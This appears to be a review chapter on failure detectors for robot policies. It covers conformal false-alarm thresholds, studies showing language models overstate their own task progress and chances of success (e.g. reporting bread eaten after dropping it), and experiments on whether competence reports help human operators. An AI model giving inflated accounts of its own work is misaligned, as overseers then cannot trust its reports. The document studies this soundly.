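Each of these detectors produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it may go before the alarm sounds. *Conformal prediction* is a way to choose this threshold from past runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate δ. It makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. The simplest version that Römer and colleagues use works as follows:

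1. Collect n successful runs that played no part in training the detector, and write down the highest score that each run reached.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and call them M₍₁₎ to M₍ₙ₎.
3. Consider the next successful run. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all n + 1 scores are ranked together.
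4. Its score is therefore no higher than M₍ₖ₎ with a probability of k/(n + 1), leaving ties aside.
5. To keep false alarms at or below δ, choose the smallest k for which k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − δ, and use M₍ₖ₎ as the threshold.

In symbols,

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,\qquad P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{success})\le 1-\frac{k}{n+1}\le\delta$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. The detector raises an alarm during a run if and only if the run's highest score is above the threshold, so the limit applies to the whole run, however many times the detector checks.

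For example, suppose nine successful deliveries had highest scores of 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52 and 0.77, and the hospital accepts false alarms on 20% of successful deliveries. k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.52. The next successful delivery exceeds it only if it ranks ninth or tenth out of ten, which has a 20% chance. For a limit of 10%, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.77. For 5%, k would have to be 10, but there are only nine scores, so none of them is high enough to be the threshold.

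For a limit of δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 successful runs, which is 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. When the number of runs is close to this minimum, the threshold is the highest recorded score, and one unusual run can set it so high that the detector misses most failures.

A fixed threshold works poorly for scores that normally rise during a run, so *SAFE* and Römer and colleagues also use a threshold that changes over time. It is the average score of successful runs at each point in time, plus a margin based on the largest deviation of each such run from that average. The same ranking argument gives the same limit on false alarms.

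### What the guarantee covers

The limit holds only if the successful runs happen in the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold. Statisticians call this assumption *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the runs is equally likely. If the hospital sets the threshold on night deliveries and then uses it during visiting hours, the assumption fails and the false alarm rate could be anything.

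The limit also holds only on average across possible sets of past runs. With 19 runs and a limit of 5%, the hospital has about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of getting a threshold whose true false alarm rate is above 10%. Recording more runs reduces this risk.

Conformal prediction does not limit the rate of missed failures, because the calculation never uses a failed run. Even a detector that produced random numbers could meet a 5% limit on false alarms, but it would raise an alarm on only about 5% of failures.

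When failures are rare, most alarms at the 5% setting may be false even though the guarantee holds. An alarm therefore doesn't mean that the run has a 95% chance of failing. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure with a "nominal confidence", which is easy to misread that way.

Römer and colleagues compared three kinds of threshold, averaging over limits from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms on successful runs | Guarantee? |
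|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 59% | 13% | Yes |
| Changes over time, set for whole runs | 72% | 16% | Yes |
| Changes over time, set for each moment separately | 91% | 35% | No |

Their headline accuracy of 78% comes from the last row. The threshold in that row allows a small chance of a false alarm at every moment, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a run. An operator who wants the guarantee has to accept that the detector misses 28% to 41% of failures.

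Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced more false alarms than the limits allowed. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because most of the test runs took place under conditions that differed from the calibration runs, such as blocks of a different size. The strict guarantee also requires separate runs for training the novelty score and setting the thresholds, but the researchers used the same successful runs for both. They had only ten such runs for each real task, and by the formula above, ten runs can't guarantee a limit below about 9%.

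The limit on false alarms also depends on how a detector combines its scores. If an alarm requires both scores to exceed their thresholds, as in the method of Römer and colleagues, it can't produce more false alarms than either score alone, so the limit stays at δ. If either score is enough, as in *VLA-FAIL*, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 2δ. To keep the total at 5%, each threshold would need a limit of 2.5%, and therefore at least 39 successful runs.

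Seligmann and colleagues used 20 runs and a limit of 5% for each score, so each threshold was the highest score among those runs. The table shows five of their twelve combinations of task and model.

| Real task and model | Failures caught by comparing plans | Failures caught by novelty | Failures caught by either | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
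| Blocks, π0.5 | 82% | 3% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 50% | 61% | 69% | 33% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 35% | 53% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 17% | 24% | 33% | 0% |

The same method with the same setting caught every failure in one case and a third of them in another. Seligmann and colleagues point out that one outlier among 20 runs can raise a threshold a lot, which may explain some of the low figures. The false alarm rates are rough because each combination had only about 80 runs in total. Still, an operator who knew only that the detector ran at the "5% setting" could not tell which row applied. The researchers warn against relying only on the detector's predictions for safety around people.

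### When conditions change

A hospital would often want to use a detector on tasks or in conditions that differ from those in its calibration runs. *SAFE* tested this kind of use by setting thresholds on familiar tasks and then counting false alarms on new ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. The competing detectors did not consistently stay within the limit either.

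Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the detector for such changes. They take ordinary tasks, add distracting objects or clutter, reword the instructions, and run the robot again. They add the new runs to both the detector's training data and the data used to set its threshold. For the hospital robot, this could mean staging deliveries with wheelchairs and trolleys in the way before letting it use the corridor.

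They tested this with π0 and π0-FAST on a real arm, under stronger changes such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting. The F1 scores in the table combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over alarm settings from 10% to 90%.

| Detector | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| *SAFE* | 0.41 | 0.75 |
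| *SAFECAST* | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added runs helped with both models. But with π0, even the improved detector had a lower F1 score than an alarm that always sounds. Such an alarm is useless to an operator, and its F1 score is misleadingly high when most runs fail, as they did here. The comparison still shows that neither detector worked well on π0 under the changed conditions.

Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a detector trained in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs, did better than one trained only on real runs. A hospital might then need real deliveries only to set the threshold. However, staged runs cover only the changes somebody thought of, and Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that such runs restore exchangeability. The false alarm limit is therefore not guaranteed for deliveries in conditions that nobody staged.

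Detectors that only read a network's signals don't change the robot's behavior until an alarm sounds and the robot stops or asks for help. Changing the robot's own model is riskier because the robot may get worse at its task. In Godwin's work on CalVLA, as the model got better at telling successes from failures, it succeeded at its tasks less often. A hospital comparing two versions of a delivery robot should therefore count completed deliveries as well as correct warnings.

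## How accurate are AI models when asked to judge their own performance?

A hospital that buys its robot as a closed product may have no access to a world model or to a network's internal signals. If the robot's software includes a multimodal model, a large network that takes in text and images and outputs text, the operator can still ask it how likely the robot is to get a parcel to the fourth floor. The model will give a percentage, but it generates that percentage the same way as any other text and may not have simulated the delivery or counted past ones. The only way to find out how accurate these percentages are is to compare many of them with what happened.

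### Eight models doing simulated housework

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, made this comparison for household tasks in a simulator. They tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro. They did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better.

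Each model controlled a simulated body in the same 100 tasks, which ranged from simple gestures to cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. Each round, the model received one image from the body's point of view, a written list of visible objects and their states, and a record of its earlier actions and reports. It then chose one of 42 actions, such as picking up an object or opening a door. It had two or three rounds for the simplest tasks and 15 for the hardest.

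The researchers also programmed 17 kinds of disturbance, such as a door not responding, the body stopping halfway to its target, or an object falling from its hand. The model received no error message, so it had to notice these events in the next image or list. About half of the 800 runs had no disturbance, and the average was just under one per run.

Before starting, the model predicted which of the task's requirements it would meet. In each round, it reported which ones it had met so far, whether its last action had led to progress, no change or a loss, and what it now expected to achieve by the end. Afterwards, it reported what it had achieved. It gave a confidence level with every report, and the researchers checked each report against the simulator's records. They counted a list of requirements as correct only if it matched the records exactly.

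The models' forecasts generally started close to complete success and became more accurate as the task went on, but their reports of current progress became less accurate. Late in a task, the models overestimated the share of requirements they had met by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because "nothing done yet" is usually correct early in a task, whereas later the model has to check what each new action achieved and whether earlier results still hold.

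Models recognized real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed. For GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek, about 70% of these false reports came from actions on the wrong object. (GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, sorted the errors into categories, so the shares are approximate.)

The models also missed setbacks. In one run, the task was to find some bread, eat it and lie down, but a disturbance made the body drop the bread uneaten. The model reported progress with 88% confidence. Its stated reason was that the empty hand suggested the eating was complete. The bread was in plain view on the floor, and the body's hunger level, which was part of the model's input, had not changed.

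Such errors can also affect the forecast. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by an average of 31 points and forecast accuracy fell by 27. The hospital robot's operator might therefore see the predicted chance of success rise just after the parcel had slid off the tray.

The models were overconfident, but their confidence still gave some indication of whether a report was correct. Across all models and types of report, the AUROC for separating correct reports from incorrect ones ranged from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.93. The table shows the AUROC for two types of report and the expected calibration error (ECE) for the first.

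| Model | Forecast before starting: AUROC | Forecast before starting: ECE | ECE after recalibration | Effect of the last action: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
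| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

Yang and colleagues recalibrated the scores by fitting one curve per model and type of report, much as Zollo and Zemel did for action probabilities. This reduced the calibration error in every case, but a lower error doesn't necessarily make the scores useful. For Gemini's reports on the effect of its last action, the error fell from 0.20 to 0.0003 because the curve moved all the scores close to the average accuracy, but the scores were still no use for deciding which reports to check.

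### Software agents predicting their own success

Most of the other evidence comes from programming. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments on models that are now at least a year old. In the first, models estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them.

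The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for each accepted job it did correctly, lost a dollar for each one it got wrong, and could see the results of its earlier jobs. The researchers selected jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would therefore break even on average.

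GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and made roughly no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted only about half of the jobs, and its profit rose. It had become more selective but no better at telling the two kinds of job apart. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

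In the third experiment, ten models worked as software agents, running commands and editing files over many steps to try to fix 499 software problems. They gave a new estimate after every step. Most models' estimates did not improve as they became familiar with each problem, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail.

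Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three newer models 100 harder programming tasks and had a second copy of each model estimate the chance of success. The most extreme result for finished code came from Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 22% of the tasks, while the copy reviewing its code predicted 77%.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted from the finished work | Predicted when told to look for bugs |
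|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished code did not help the reviewers pick out the failures. Their AUROCs were 0.51 to 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for copies that had seen only the task and the existing code. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

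Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates for all three models. For GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so recalibration could have had the same effect with fewer resources. For the other two models, they fell further for bad code than for good code, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chance of success partway through the work. Confidence usually fell, unlike in Barkan and colleagues' results for the Sonnet models, and it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 gave itself an average chance of only 17%, which was too low. The prompt included a suggestion to look for signs of confusion, which may explain part of the drop. A model's stated confidence can therefore be too high or too low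 depending on when and how someone asks.

### How a robot's situation differs

A robot's completed steps can later be undone, as the dropped bread shows, whereas code stays as the agent left it. An operator therefore needs the robot to keep checking earlier steps, which the models in the household tests did badly.

Software also gives clearer feedback. A program that fails usually returns an error message, but the hospital robot can detect that its parcel has fallen off only if its designers fitted a sensor for it. Yang and colleagues found that all eight models generally lowered their confidence after an explicit error message but often missed disturbances that came without one.

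The type of feedback may also affect confidence directly. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a small language model's average confidence in its wrong answers to factual questions rose from 0.88 to 0.95 when they trained it to search the web. Its confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems fell from 0.97 to 0.89 when they trained it to run code. They attribute the difference to search results being noisy and code output being definite. A camera image seems closer to a search result in this respect, but the study tested only one small model and no robots.

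In a real robot, the multimodal model may only plan the steps while a separate network, such as a VLA model, moves the arm. The percentage on the operator's screen is then partly the planner's estimate of the other network's skill, and the planner may have no access to the signals that would reveal a poor grip. The household simulator left out this difficulty because an action such as picking up a cup was a single command. It also gave the models a written list of objects and paused while they chose their next action. A robot in a hospital corridor gets no such list, and its surroundings keep changing while it plans.

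A delivery robot repeats similar trips every day, whereas programming tests mostly use tasks that an agent does once. So the hospital could compare thousands of the robot's stated percentages with recorded outcomes and correct them, as long as the conditions and the software stayed the same.

### Tested causes and conjectures

Researchers have tested several explanations for overconfidence, mostly on small models answering questions. One cause is the training that turns a text-predicting network into an assistant that follows instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, the assistants were more accurate, but their average calibration error was 0.22 in their normal chat format, versus 0.06 for the original networks.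 They were also worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence.

In the same experiments, models favored answers presented as their own. The researchers showed a model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Depending on how they asked, the model's confidence was on average 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be its own.

This can't be the whole explanation for software agents. Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's code on 25 tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both models overestimated both sets of code.

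A model's self-assessment also depends on how the question is asked. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to give a number. Asking a model for a percentage to show on an operator's screen may therefore make its overconfidence worse.

Asking a model to rate its effort or ability might identify wrong answers better than asking how confident it is. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their finished answers on several scales for 38 kinds of task. Effort and ability ratings often separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence ratings did, and effort was especially informative on reasoning tasks. They claim only that the effort rating helps to predict failure, not that a model experiences effort.

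In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) examined two models with about 3 billion parameters each and found a small set of internal components that raised the stated confidence in wrong answers. Adjusting ten of these components lowered the calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other. This shows where the inflated confidence arises in these models, but not why training produced those components.

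A popular theory blames reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Suppose that one of two possible answers is right 60% of the time for questions of a certain kind, and the model gives it with probability p. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

$$0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.2\,p$$

This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model toward giving that answer every time. Training a model to predict text instead maximizes

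$$0.6\ln p+0.4\ln(1-p)$$

which is highest at p = 0.6, the true frequency. Both Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argue along these lines that rewarding only correctness leads to overconfidence.

The experimental support is mixed. Xie and colleagues started with a small model already trained with reinforcement learning. Further training on example answers cut its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, as the theory predicts. But further reinforcement learning also lowered the error slightly, to 0.135, which they attribute to the model getting more answers right. The theory is also about the probabilities a network assigns to its possible answers, so explaining the percentage a model writes when asked how confident it is takes a further step.

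If rewards contribute to inaccurate confidence, changing them should help. Xuan and colleagues added a reward for accurate confidence, which reduced the calibration error of web-search agents by up to 68%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training a weak agent's confidence on the outcomes of whole tasks made that confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure. These agents worked with text, so the same training still needs to be tested on robots that rely on cameras.

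Other explanations remain conjecture. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticize it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible finished code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. Both explanations fit the results, but neither paper isolates the effect.

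### Do more capable models judge themselves better?

The evidence that more capable models know their limits better is weak. Barkan and colleagues found no general improvement in newer or larger models, apart from a trend among Claude models on the short programming tasks. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than others on the long tasks. In the household tests, the models that completed more tasks also tended to judge their progress more accurately, but a model's rank in its maker's range was a poor predictor of either. GPT-6.1 Terra did better than GPT-6.1 Sol at both, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5.5.

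Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, with two models of 9 billion parameters. The comparison matters for robots because a small model can run on a robot's own computer without a network connection. The models estimated their chance of completing each of 189 command-line tasks from the description alone. The estimates were too high by 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and by 22 to 41 points for the small models. Adding these gaps to the actual success rates gives the approximate average predictions:

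| Model | Easier tasks: success | Easier tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: success | Harder tasks: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

On the easier tasks, the three predictions are within 9 points of each other, while the success rates differ by up to 31 points. GLM-5.2's advantage there came mostly from succeeding more often, which brought its results closer to a prediction that all the models would have made. On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

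The larger model, GLM-5.2, did judge finished work better than the small models. For each of the easier tasks, Suvarna and colleagues gave every model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and asked it to choose the attempt most likely to have succeeded. GLM-5.2 chose a successful attempt for 65% of the tasks, and the small models did so for 54% to 55%. Random choice would have scored 42% and perfect choice 85%. Because all the models judged the same attempts, their own success rates could not affect this result.

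Other research also suggests that more skilled models are not necessarily better at judging themselves. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions and found that smaller models were less accurate but ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as larger models did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that large models' descriptions of their own behavior were not detectably more accurate than those of small models. When large models did predict behavior better, their predictions fitted smaller models about as well as themselves, which suggests that they had learned how AI assistants behave in general. For the hospital, knowing which deliveries are generally hard for robots would be useful, but it would not reveal problems specific to this robot, such as a weak motor in one wheel.

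Very capable models can also be badly overconfident at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it settled nine (10%), while its average estimate was 62%. The selection probably explains some of the gap, because choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to pick out overestimates.

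The model was much better at ranking the problems by how likely it was to settle them (AUROC 0.71) than at estimating the probabilities themselves. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

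## Do competence reports help people rely on a robot appropriately?

An accurate estimate of a robot's competence is useful to an operator only if it improves their decisions. The hospital's operator might ignore a low estimate, or follow a high one that is wrong. Only a few experiments have tested competence reports with robots, and most were run online with simulated machines. Studies of pilots, drivers and users of software assistants fill some of the gaps.

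### Steering a robot across a dark map

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant had to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the places it had already been. Participants could steer with four buttons, let the robot drive itself, switch between the two at any time, or abort the mission. Driving into a crater ended the task in either mode. Debris knocked the robot into a neighboring square, but only when it was driving itself.

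Each task started with 5 bonus points. The penalty was 5 points for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each step steered by hand, so 30 manual steps lost as many points as aborting. Letting the robot drive all the way had a higher expected score than aborting only if the robot had more than a 40% chance of arriving.

On some tasks, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, using one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". For an *informed* report, the software based the label on an outcome score from 100 simulated runs. For a *random* report, it picked a label by chance. Each participant saw one kind of report and also did a set of tasks with no report. Some participants got a good driver, and others got one that made a random move about half the time.

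People failed less often with informed reports than with none, and they aborted more often. Conlon and colleagues put the strength of the association at 0.22 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1, and call it moderate. Their own test statistic points to something weaker. For two kinds of report and three possible outcomes, the usual formula gives

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{19.8}{904}}\approx 0.15$$

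where N is the number of tasks. The result is still unlikely to be pure chance, although the test treated the 904 tasks as independent when each person did several of them.

The test also compared the whole mix of successes, aborts and failures. Failures fell while aborts rose, so the comparison doesn't show how many more robots reached the goal. In the hospital, an abort would mean that a porter carries the parcel, which is useful if the robot would have got stuck but wastes the porter's time if it would have arrived.

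Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of this comparison. It shows that informed reports led to fewer failures than no reports, but not how much of the benefit came from the reports being accurate, because a random warning might also make people more careful.

### Measuring who is in control

To see whether the reports changed people's behavior during a task, the researchers counted the moves that the robot and the participant each made:

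$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{person}}}$$

This is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the person did. If the robot made 24 moves and the person 6, it is 0.6.

Participants took over more on tasks labeled "bad" or "very bad" and let the robot do more of the driving on the others. But they tended to follow a label whether or not it was accurate, so a random "very good" could lead someone to let the robot drive through a field of craters. Participants had no good way to tell accurate reports from random ones in a few short tasks, and an operator in their first week with a delivery robot would have much the same problem.

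The control proportion shows who drove, and not whether that was the right choice. Someone who gives the robot 80% of the moves may have taken over for exactly the wrong fifth. A more direct measure of appropriate reliance compares two kinds of case:

$$D=P(\text{rely}\mid\text{robot competent})-P(\text{rely}\mid\text{robot not competent})$$

An operator who sends the robot on 90% of the deliveries it would complete and 60% of those it would fail has a D of 0.30. An operator who always or never sends it has a D of zero. Computing D requires knowing how the robot would have done on each task, which is hard to find out in a hospital, though easy in a simulator.

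### Why trust didn't have to rise

After each set of four tasks, participants rated the robot's reliability and capability. A good driver raised both ratings by about one standard deviation compared with the driver that made random moves. Informed reports raised them slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability). The researchers suspect the questionnaire partly explains these small differences, because people may have rated the robot's driving and ignored its ability to assess itself.

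A good report might also leave average trust unchanged. Suppose the hospital operator, without any reports, trusts the robot 5 out of 10 on every delivery. With accurate reports, that might become 8 at night and 2 during visiting hours. The operator now relies on the robot far more sensibly, but a questionnaire about the whole day would still record a 5, because a single rating can't detect an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution.

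Two older experiments support this reading. *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of how well the car could cope took back control faster when they needed to than drivers without it, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, so judging the display by trust alone would have missed its benefit.

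In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) studied a robot whose reliability dropped during some runs. Showing people the robot's confidence changed how they divided control, independently of how much they trusted the robot. The researchers also asked about trust during the run and found that early failures caused a loss of trust that questionnaires at the end didn't show.

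Trust can also rise for reasons that have little to do with competence. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) describes a pilot study in which people solved a mystery with a small talking robot. One version of the robot offered encouragement and help when a person seemed stuck or frustrated, and the other mostly answered questions. People reported more trust in the encouraging version, with no reliable difference in how accurately they solved the puzzles. The sample was small, and because of dropouts, assignment to groups was not fully random. Still, a robot's pleasant manner can probably affect trust ratings as much as an honest competence report can.

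Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, give another reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. They cite research showing that people have different mental models of robots and interpret the same question differently.

### Approving deliveries and flying through ice

An experiment in Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis used the doughnut truck and the motorcycle gang. On Mechanical Turk, 255 people looked at maps of possible deliveries and decided whether to authorize or cancel each one. They earned money for deliveries that arrived, paid a large penalty if the gang caught a truck they had sent, and paid a small one for canceling. Some saw the outcome score in words, some saw the solver-quality score, some saw both, and a control group saw neither.

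The group with both reports did significantly better than the others, completing more deliveries on average, and reported slightly more trust. This task is closer to the hospital operator's than the grid task is, because the decision comes before the robot leaves and nobody can take control later. The result suggests that people can combine two scores, at least when the scores are short phrases and people have time to read them.

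Later papers from Conlon's group add less independent evidence than their number suggests. *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* also describes an online study of a navigation task, and finds that reports helped operators understand when reliance was appropriate. This may well be the same experiment as the one with 155 people, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes its live-robot part, in which one of the researchers acted as the operator, as a small demonstration. In *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 people worked with a real ground robot that updated its reports as it explored, while they also did other tasks. This is much closer to the situation at the hospital desk, but the project's page gives only the study's aims and no results.

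The best evidence from trained professionals is older and comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

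The pilots shown updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The hospital could show its operator an average success rate or a case-by-case estimate, and here the case-by-case estimate worked better. However, the pilots could see and feel the aircraft respond within seconds, an advantage the operator may lack.

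### Warnings on the wrong cases

In all of these studies, the system's confidence was informative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines what happens when it is barely informative. The system is an AI puzzle partner with no body, but its job resembles a robot's. A person who can't see the board describes a piece and a location, and the AI picks a piece and places it.

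The researchers showed 210 people recorded turns from such games and asked what they would do next, such as accept the move, undo it or ask for an explanation. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions. The first showed only the AI's original message, and the second added a precise description of the piece it had placed. The third and fourth also added a phrase expressing uncertainty to some of these descriptions. The fifth showed the original message and the board itself.

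In the first hedged version, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which no real system could do. In the second, hedges appeared whenever the AI's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough. The last column is D, in percentage points.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference |
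|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 21 |
| Description, hedges placed using the correct answers | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, hedges placed using the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right from wrong at all. Perfectly aimed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty were significantly worse than the perfectly aimed ones, and did no better than the plain descriptions. (They look worse in the table, but that difference could be chance.)

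The AI expressed uncertainty about 42 moves, 29 of which (69%) were wrong. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, hedging at random would have done nearly as well. On the 13 right moves that were hedged, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. On the wrong moves without a hedge, it rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as reassurance. A robot that warns its operator about some deliveries likewise implies that the others can be relied on.

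The participants rated recordings and faced no consequences for their choices, so the results measure stated intentions. The AI's uncertainty on these turns had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, and several of the robot scores in earlier sections did no better. A hospital that showed operators such a score could expect them to send fewer deliveries, with about the same share of bad ones.

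Hedging doesn't always have this effect. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, as one in which hedged answers lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. The original paper reports a better result. In the experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. So hedging can help or harm, and the result seems to depend more on which answers are hedged than on whether the system hedges at all.

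### Observed performance, and what the person can do instead

Operators also watch what the robot does. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's confidence in its predictions and let them observe its accuracy. The stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was correct, but the observed accuracy had more influence on whether they followed the prediction.

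A hospital operator who sees a delivery robot fail repeatedly at "90% confidence" will probably stop believing the number, which helps protect against an overconfident system. But an operator who has watched 50 smooth deliveries may also approve the first one with a low score, even though the report is meant to flag such deliveries.

Accurate competence reports may not improve an operator's decisions, even if the operator follows them perfectly. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to guess, with the help of a model's predictions, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People who saw the model's confidence sensibly accepted its high-confidence predictions more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them.

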